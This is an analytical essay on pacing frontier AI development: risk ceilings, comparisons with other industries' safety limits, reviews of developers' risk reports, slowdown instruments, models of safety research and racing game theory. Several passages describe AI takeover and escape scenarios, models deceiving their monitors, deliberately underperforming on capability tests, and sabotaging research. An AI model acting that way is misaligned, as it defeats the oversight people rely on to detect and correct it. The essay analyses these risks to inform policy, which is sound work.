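*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes that the government cap the risk each company may create in a given period. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the company's risk, and the weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below the limit. One example limit in the paper is 1% existential risk per company per month.

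The figure follows from four judgements. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An unregulated race through that period would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies would be at the frontier.

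Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same risk *h*, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − *h*)⁵⁴. Setting this to 60%, a total risk of 40%, gives *h* = 0.94%, which rounds to 1%. At exactly 1%, the total risk is 42%.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 18-month duration is doubtful because it assumes that nobody slows down, and the cap is meant to slow companies down. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone. If the companies used that year, the period would last 30 months, and a steady risk of 1% per company per month would add up to a 60% chance of takeover. To keep the total at 40%, the average monthly risk per company would have to be 0.57%.

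A ceiling is also a poor guide to total risk, because a company might reach it only briefly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the same scenario with danger that rises steeply as AI improves. At full speed, three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6% per company per month, which causes exactly a year of delay in the model. If all three companies stayed at that ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than with no regulation. Under one policy that Gan simulates, the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end, and the total risk is 8%. A regulator who wants to limit total risk therefore needs a budget for it as well as a ceiling.

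Even a ceiling of 1% a month is lax by the standards of the earlier table. If a training run and the use that follows last six months, the risk is about 6% per run, which is more than the expected value rule allows for a 5% benefit. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high", but defends it by comparing a regulated race with an unregulated one that would probably end in takeover, whereas the rules in the table compare a run with stopping safely. If every country had agreed to stop, the same ceiling would be much too high.

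Regulators would also have to define the event they were trying to prevent. The group suggests using early signs of a takeover, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, because governments might have lost the power to act by the time a billion people had died. The same cap on risk is stricter when applied to early signs than to ruin, because people might still regain control after some of those signs.

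### Limits in other industries

Other industries accept far less risk. According to the AI Futures Project, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic aircraft failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread over the hours in a month, is about 14,000 times as high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for members of the public. Three AI companies at 1% a month would create a combined risk of about 30% a year, roughly 3,000 times that limit.

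These limits apply to accidents that other people survive. If 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would bring one down about every 33 years. The airline industry can bear that loss and learn from it. Stuart Russell has argued that the limit for extinction from AI should be far stricter than the one for nuclear accidents, and the difference in scale supports his argument. A limit a thousand times stricter than the reactor goal would be one in ten million a year, less than a tenth of the upper estimate for all natural causes of extinction.

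A risk limit copied from another industry would not account for AI's potential benefits. An airline passenger who accepts slightly more risk gets a cheaper ticket, but a patient with a fatal disease might get a cure from AI. Aviation can also meet its limit at a price passengers will pay because engineers understand aircraft well, whereas nobody can yet show that a frontier model meets a similar limit.

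Experts on AI policy only mildly favour borrowing these numbers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts in autumn 2024 and scored their answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support for basing AI limits on those of other safety-critical industries averaged 0.61, about the same as for relying on expert opinion (0.63) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Respondents agreed somewhat more strongly (0.82) that limits from other industries may not suit AI.

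### What developers promise

Developers have not said how much risk of ruin they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. None defined its tolerance by combining a severity of harm with a probability.

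Some companies defined acceptable risk only in part. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not state what probability of such harm would be too high. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage for misuse, but no figure for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment because it considered its thresholds in that area exploratory.

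Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy requires. A vague policy makes it hard to detect when a company is less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both left themselves room to judge their safeguards against what competitors do, so the risk they accept can rise without anyone deciding that it should.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the new version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science is changing quickly, but a limit is not a useful risk ceiling if the company can move it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

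Anthropic publishes detailed assessments of its models, in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Reading these phrases as a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm gives a remaining risk of 2%, while reading them as 0.5% and 90% gives 0.05%. The first result exceeds the 1% budget, so only expected value maximization would allow the run, but the second fits within it.

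METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these assessments and broadly agreed with their conclusions, but often found the evidence too weak to support them. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It added that its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but such evidence comes too late to guide the decision to release a model.

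Anthropic also concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It found that a survey of staff was too small and too coarse to reveal much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

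Reviewers responded similarly to the August report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason becomes weaker with every frontier training run, because each run is meant to make models more capable. In November, METR (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

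For automated research, the agreed description of the risk went from "very low" in the winter to "low" in the summer, but these labels don't show whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of the total risk from AI differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a group of experts who put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It reports that Amodei, by contrast, puts the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

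The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. A catastrophe can fall well short of extinction, and people could survive a takeover. Some estimates cover a few years and others most of a century. The AI Futures Project's 75% is also conditional on companies racing at full speed from automated coding to AI better than any expert. But the experts who gave 2% were answering a broader question than Amodei and still gave a much lower number, so definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement.

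To compare the estimates with the limits for a single run, suppose that companies complete ten record-setting runs a year until 2050, and that Amodei's "few decades" end then too. For the AI Futures Project's scenario, suppose that three companies each complete two runs a year for 18 months. If every run in a scenario carries the same risk, the averages are:

| Estimate | Total risk | Number of runs | Average risk per run |
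|---|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2% | 240 | 0.008% |
| Amodei | 25% | 240 | 0.12% |
| AI Futures Project, at full speed | 75% | 9 | 14% |

If each run brings a 5% benefit, the experts' estimate is low enough for every rule that allows any risk, although 240 such runs would together exceed a 1% risk budget meant to last until 2050. Amodei's estimate is low enough for the expected value and logarithmic rules but exceeds the budget rule's limit of 0.05% per run. The AI Futures Project's estimate is too high for every rule.

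The highest average is about 1,700 times the lowest, while the expected-value limit is less than 100 times the budget's limit. People who disagree about whether to start a run may therefore disagree more about the facts than about how to weigh them. The averages also don't show when the danger is greatest. If most of it is in a few runs near the end, almost any rule would allow the next run, and the hard decisions would come later.

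### Whether anyone can verify a risk below 1%

Most of the limits in the first table are useful only if somebody can tell whether a run meets them. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed liked the idea of a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), but they agreed that reliable ways to estimate the risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may understate it (1.44). Their average response was 0 when asked whether a system that exceeds the limit should stay off the market.

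Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also considers it hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk, even for a period of months. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

A record of past training runs without ruin cannot show that the risk per run is low enough. Establishing a risk below 1% takes 300 runs without ruin. It takes 1,400 to establish a risk below the logarithmic limit of 0.21%, and about 6,000 for the budget's limit of 0.05%.

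Engineers can combine safeguards to show that a risk is very small without waiting for thousands of disasters. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. A developer could likewise train a model carefully, monitor it and lock down the computers it runs on. But these safeguards may not be independent. A model capable of deceiving its monitors may also find a weak point in the computers' security. If there is a 1% chance that one hidden flaw defeats every safeguard, adding more safeguards with the same flaw will never bring the chance of failure below 1%.

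The safety argument can also be wrong. Suppose an assessor calculates a risk of 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 10%. The possible mistake alone contributes 0.1%, which is ten times the calculated risk and twice the budget's limit of 0.05%. To certify that a training run meets that limit, assessors would need to be extremely sure of their methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda of questions about how to model such risks that were still open as of September 2026.

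Using several assessors would reduce the influence of any one mistake, but the result would depend on how regulators combined their estimates. If three assessors put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average would be 3.7% and the median 1%. If regulators used the average, a company would fail a 1% limit mostly because of one pessimist. The average is still the better choice for a danger this serious, since the pessimist may be the one who has noticed the problem. But averaging also gives companies a strong reason to press for the pessimist's removal, and the AI Futures Project warns that it would be difficult to build an institution able to resist such pressure.

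Outsiders also need to see the evidence. METR had extensive access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all would not have settled every question.

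A low risk is easiest to verify when a model is too weak to take control even if it tried. Testers can give it tasks that taking control would require, such as breaking into a well-defended network or running a long project without help, and confirm that it fails, provided that it isn't failing on purpose. METR's agreement with Anthropic has rested largely on such limits on what models can do. For a model that could succeed, assessors would have to show that it won't try or that others would stop it, and no existing method for showing either can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.05% risk. Until one can, a regulator who requires proof that a run meets the budget's 0.05% limit will in practice forbid the same runs as one who follows strict precaution.

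## Ways to control the pace, and when slowing down lowers the total risk

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve. Nobody can yet verify that a training run carries a risk below 1%, so most proposals for slowing AI would limit something easier to observe, such as how a company uses its chips. But developers who go slowly also spend longer with each dangerous model, so whether pacing makes people safer depends on what they do with the extra time.

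### What each instrument fixes

A frontier company divides its computing power (compute) among customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described four ways for the US government to slow the capability research. Under a pause, companies would have to use all their compute for customers. Under compute minimums, they would have to use, for example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Under a lag, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under a risk ceiling, companies could do anything that independent assessors judged safe enough. OpenAI's leaders later suggested a capability limit that no company would cross until it had shown adequate safeguards.

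| Instrument | What it fixes | What can still vary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No frontier training | The danger from existing models | Companies can stockpile data and ideas for later |
| Compute minimums | The share of compute left for capability research | How much progress that share brings | Safety research is hard to tell from capability research |
| Lag | The age of the AI that helps with research | How much compute the research uses | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
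| Risk ceiling | The estimated danger per month | The speed of development | It relies on the assessors' judgement |
| Capability limit | How capable the best model may be | How fast companies reach the limit | Companies can game the measurement |

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more capable. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of the research that counts toward the safety minimum. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work alone, but every competitor would benefit too. But companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the research less relevant to real models. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it if the rule worked.

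A lag slows progress most when AI is improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one. It also postpones the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

The risk ceiling is the only one of the group's four instruments that limits the danger directly. A company that caught a model trying to escape could get back under the ceiling by withdrawing the model, whereas compute minimums would allow the model to keep running. In August the AI Futures Project considered a ceiling the best option in principle, but warned that a government could abuse the ceiling to punish a company it disliked.

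### The proposals of 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They wanted the tools because society "may need the option to buy time" and no company or country wants to slow down alone. This is the reasoning behind option value. Someone who maximizes expected value and someone who puts avoiding ruin first could both support this request, since having the tools does not commit anyone to using them.

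Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress now. In his first essay, he argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the risks of AI was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's more capable models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination.

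His second essay, in November, outlines a law whose most specific measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. His position is close to maximizing expected value, combined with a belief that careful work can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it.

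The AI Futures Project replied the next day that pausing should come first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

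Lifland also estimates the delay from the milder measures. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version, which would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they show that a company slows down little if it delays one activity and continues the rest.

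Lifland wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Lifland's exception for China makes more sense as an attempt to minimize the total probability of ruin than as strict precaution, which would not let a country take a forbidden risk because a rival was taking it. Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei expects people to learn a lot in a year or two, whereas Lifland thinks many years are necessary.

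On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and loosening the limits as safeguards improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this puts avoiding ruin ahead of every benefit. But the commitment would constrain little until somebody sets the limits and decides which safeguards are good enough. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

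### How to measure a capability limit

The yardstick Altman and Brockman mention is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. If it gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. The pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so both fall as the model's predictions improve.

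A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on compute, because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason but is not sure it is the right measure.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives figures that illustrate this problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o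 and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

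These are strong objections to using loss alone. To address them, Kaplan proposes also measuring how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Companies could try to game these measurements too. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a capability test, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model on the tested tasks.

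Even a perfect capability limit would not cap the total risk. It would stop developers from moving to a stronger model, but the strongest permitted model would stay in use, and any state hazard would keep adding to that total.

### When speed changes the total risk

Suppose AI must pass through ten levels of capability, with a state hazard of 1% a year at each. A developer who spends one year at each level exposes the world to ten years of danger and a 9.5% chance of ruin. At half the speed, the danger lasts 20 years and the chance of ruin is 18%. If there is instead only step hazard, with a 1% risk at each move to a new level, the chance of ruin is about 9.5% at either speed.

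If *v* is the speed in levels per year, *h* the yearly state hazard and *k* the step hazard, each level adds

*h*/*v* + *k*

to the cumulative hazard. Slowing down raises *h*/*v* and leaves *k* unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this argument about technology in general to claim that people who care about long-term survival should often welcome faster progress. If humanity is going to pass through a dangerous period anyway, it is better to pass through it quickly.

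The conclusion changes if haste makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because developers have less time to notice problems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate from development grow in proportion to *v* raised to a power ζ (zeta). Each level takes 1/*v* years, so its step hazard becomes *k* × *v*^(ζ−1). If ζ = 1, speed makes no difference to this part. If ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the danger of every step, and each level adds

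*h*/*v* + *k* × *v*.

This total is lowest when *v* = √(*h*/*k*). With *h* = 1% and *k* = 4%, the safest speed is half a level per year, which adds 4% risk per level. Going twice or half as fast adds 5%. The safest speed is therefore between zero and the maximum. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high".

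They also explain why the hazard rate in their simulation rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. While people are poor, each extra dollar matters too much for them to spend any on safety, so the hazard grows with technology. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less and the future becomes more valuable, so safety becomes worth paying for.

In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. How fast it then falls depends on the curvature of utility. If the curvature is above 1, the rate falls fast enough to keep the total hazard finite, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If the curvature is exactly 1, the rate falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is elapsed time, so the total hazard is infinite and ruin is eventually certain.

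Faster growth brings the safer era closer. In the simulation, a sudden jump ten years ahead would raise the long-run chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%. This small gain would disappear if the rush itself caused slightly more than a 1% risk of ruin.

The argument for speed also assumes that everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools and policies improve at their own pace, regardless of the rest of technology, so the hazard from a given level of technology falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. The total hazard is finite if the danger from technology grows more slowly than linearly with time, but speeding technology up so that its danger grows faster than linearly makes the total infinite and ruin certain.

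Slowing AI is therefore most promising if it holds back capabilities while safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that such targeted measures can do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything, and they do not oppose regulating risky technologies. Their result is a serious objection to a slowdown in which nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer.

### Buying safety with time

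The central question in Gan's model is how much safety research can achieve in a given time. The model covers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project puts between automated coding and AI better than top experts. At full speed, a frontier company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and total compute doubles every six months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against every later model. The hazard rate is

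(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × *e*^(−*S*),

so each addition of 0.69 to *S* (the natural logarithm of 2) cuts all later hazards in half. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of every later hazard. More compute helps, but with diminishing returns. A company that moved everything into safety research would use 20 times as much compute for it and learn only 2.7 times as fast.

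A regulator promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% per company. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the leading country.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.8 a month, enough to make a catastrophe 94% likely within a month. This is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute on safety, so any schedule needs at least 17.2 months.

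The 12-month deadline allows 30 months in total, so the minimum of 17.2 months fits. But if safety research were less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no policy could keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the minimum would be about 34 months.

Productivity must stay above 0.57 of its assumed value, but that may not be enough, because a company that uses all its compute for safety never develops the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that includes both safety research and development. For 12 months, all compute goes to safety research. By then the company has four times as much compute, so it can repeat its original development path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50% and use the other 87.5% for safety. This policy achieves both goals if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Nobody knows whether any policy can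 achieve both if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Cheaper versions need more productive research:

| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
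|---|---|---|---|
| One year of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 13% | 8% at 0.69, 2% at 1 |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute for safety | 1 | 4.1% | 8% at 1 |
| One year of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% at 1 |

Gan does not convert services into lives or risks, so a decision still requires one of the earlier rules. On these numbers, almost all of them favor the delay. Suppose a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying cares only about living to enjoy a safe superintelligence. A one-year delay lowers their chance of being alive by about 2.5%, but raises the chance that humanity survives from 25% to 92%, so even Bostrom's case for haste supports it. If the full-speed risk were only 2%, removing all of it would not make up for the wait, and this person would reject a delay that someone who counted future generations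 would accept.

Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research preserves customers' share but slows progress.

### Early or late

A pause is useful if the knowledge it brings prevents more danger than people face while they wait. Let *m* be the monthly growth in safety knowledge, *A* the cumulative hazard still to come and *w* the monthly hazard of standing still. A one-month pause then lowers the total hazard by about

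*m* × *A* − *w*.

At the start of Gan's scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, a large saving. Later, *A* shrinks because much of the danger has passed, and *w* grows because the current model is more dangerous. After month 15.9 of the 18, a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good. A year-long pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety research, would cut the risk from 75% to 15%.

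This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to develop the capability quickly and pause just before launch. The AI Futures Project also prefers to gain time late, when AI is more dangerous and can help with safety research. The conflict with Bostrom arises partly because he assumes a finished superintelligence is harmless until launch, whereas in Gan's scenario the most capable models are already very dangerous to keep.

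Gan also tests the case for a late pause. If safety research became three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge stopped being useful for later models, the best pause would begin after about nine months. But the risk would still be 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. If only one of the two conditions held, waiting would bring almost no benefit or none.

### When slowing down backfires

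Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. The instruments then have these effects on the 75% risk of catastrophe:

| Instrument | Change in the risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Compute minimums | +5.4 |
| Lag on the models used for research | +16.8 |
| More safety compute, taken only from customers | 0 |
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 |

The compute minimums cut capability research to 7.7% of compute, which extends the 18 months to 30. People spend longer with every dangerous model without gaining any protection, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument implies. The lag is worse because most of the time it adds comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

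The pause lowers the risk because the company's supply of chips keeps growing while it waits with a model that is still fairly safe. When work resumes, the company has four times as much compute as when it stopped and makes progress twice as fast as it would have at the same point without the pause. It therefore gets through the most dangerous levels more quickly, and the final model arrives only 5.2 months late. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model that people are exposed to during the pause is already too dangerous.

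Others consider the same burst of speed dangerous and attribute it to compute overhang, the unused potential for faster progress that builds up while chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project warns that if compute sits idle under an international agreement, a very fast takeoff could follow when the agreement ends. Gan's favourable result assumes that doubling the speed of a step doesn't make it more dangerous (ζ = 1). If it doubled the danger of each step, the pause would raise the total risk from 75% to about 78%.

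A regulator can prevent the burst by limiting capability research both during and after the pause. Gan's policy of a year's safety research does this, because the company resumes with only as much research compute as it would originally have used. A pause that simply expires lacks this limit. Companies could also stockpile training data during a pause, and their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

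A monthly risk ceiling can fail in a different way. Gan's ceiling alone would permit a total risk of 77%. To guarantee a total of no more than 8% over the 30 months, the ceiling on the three companies' combined risk would have to be about 0.28% a month. By Gan's arithmetic, the final model would then need at least 29 months of safety research using all compute, which leaves almost no time to build it before the deadline.

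A ceiling on the hazard also doesn't limit the delay. In Gan's simulations, a company that slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling finishes within the 12-month limit if safety research is as productive as expected. At half that productivity it needs 25 months, and at a quarter it needs 52. At half productivity, the ceiling raises the total risk by 6.6 points because people live for so long with a hazard just below the ceiling.

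Gan reruns the comparison with ten different assumptions about how safety research works. In all ten, compute minimums lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, and an early pause that moves compute to safety lowers it by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranges from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. These results favour rules that move compute into safety early, as long as the research achieves something. They also give some support to Lifland, who now prefers limiting research compute over blocking models that exceed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

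### Judgements, not measurements

The figures 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of a guessed level of risk, because none of Gan's inputs is a measurement of how dangerous AI is. The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgements, that regulation could lower the risk to 40%. To do this, Gan had to assume that the regulation would work like a 12-month pause with no growth in compute.

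The productivity bounds are the same whether the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, provided that the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the bounds fall slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59. But under the policy that relies on all spare compute, customers then lose 43% of their five-year services instead of 13%, because they get nothing for four of the five years.

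The results are much more sensitive to whether early safety knowledge still works on later models. If half of it does not carry over, Gan's policy of researching safety first needs research to be more productive than assumed just to keep the two promises. Amodei is probably right that researchers learn far more from today's models than they did from those of 2023. But no one has measured how much a month of research on today's models lowers the chance of losing control, or how much of the knowledge will carry over to a model that can do its own research.

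## Racing: what each rule implies when rivals will not wait

A developer that slows down controls only part of the danger, because its rivals may build the same model anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Whether accepting that risk makes sense depends on how much worse ruin would be than losing the race, and on how much one side's restraint would lower the total risk.

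### A game for two developers

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to go slowly or race, without knowing what the other will do. Their choices determine the chance of ruin and what each of them gains if there is no ruin:

| Choices | Chance of ruin | Payoffs without ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 5% | 7 each |
| Only one races | 15% | 10 for the racer, 2 for the other |
| Both race | 20% | 6 each |

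Suppose ruin is worth −*R* to each developer. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly is worth 0.95 × 7 − 0.05*R*, or 6.65 − 0.05*R*, and racing is worth 8.5 − 0.15*R*, so racing is better if *R* is below 18.5. If the rival races, going slowly is worth 1.7 − 0.15*R* and racing is worth 4.8 − 0.2*R*, so racing is better if *R* is below 62.

When *R* is below 18.5, each developer should race regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if they both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *R* is between 18.5 and 62, each does best to match the other, so both going slowly and both racing are stable outcomes. Above 62, each should go slowly even if the other races.

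In the middle range, the decision depends on how confident a developer is that its rival will go slowly. If *R* is 20, the developer should go slowly only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will too. If *R* is 40, 34% is enough.

Some developers say they are in this middle range. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks to suggest that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

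The rules for dealing with risk imply different values of *R*, and therefore different choices. For the two logarithmic rules in this table, the payoffs are multiples of today's consumption or of civilization's present size:

| What the developer does | If the rival goes slowly | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected profit, counting ruin as zero | Race | Race |
| Maximizes log utility, with Jones's value of life | Go slowly | Race |
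| Uses the logarithm with a floor of one survivor | Go slowly | Go slowly |
| Minimizes the total chance of ruin | Go slowly | Go slowly |
| Refuses any total risk above 10% | Go slowly | No acceptable option |

A developer that counts future generations would put *R* far above 62 and go slowly, even while maximizing expected value. A fixed limit on total risk gives no guidance once a rival has broken it. Caution by one developer does not make the race safe. If one developer sets *R* at 100 and the other at 10, the first goes slowly, the second races, and the chance of ruin is 15%.

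### Why a worse catastrophe may deter nobody

In this game, a high enough *R* always leads to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The winner takes everything, but if the AI is misaligned, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

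Suppose that deploying costs 1, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If a safe AI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first, going first is worth 0.9*V* − 10 − 1. Letting the rival go first is worth −10, because the rival's AI is just as dangerous. The expected loss of 10 is the same either way, so each player prefers to go first if *V* exceeds about 1.1.

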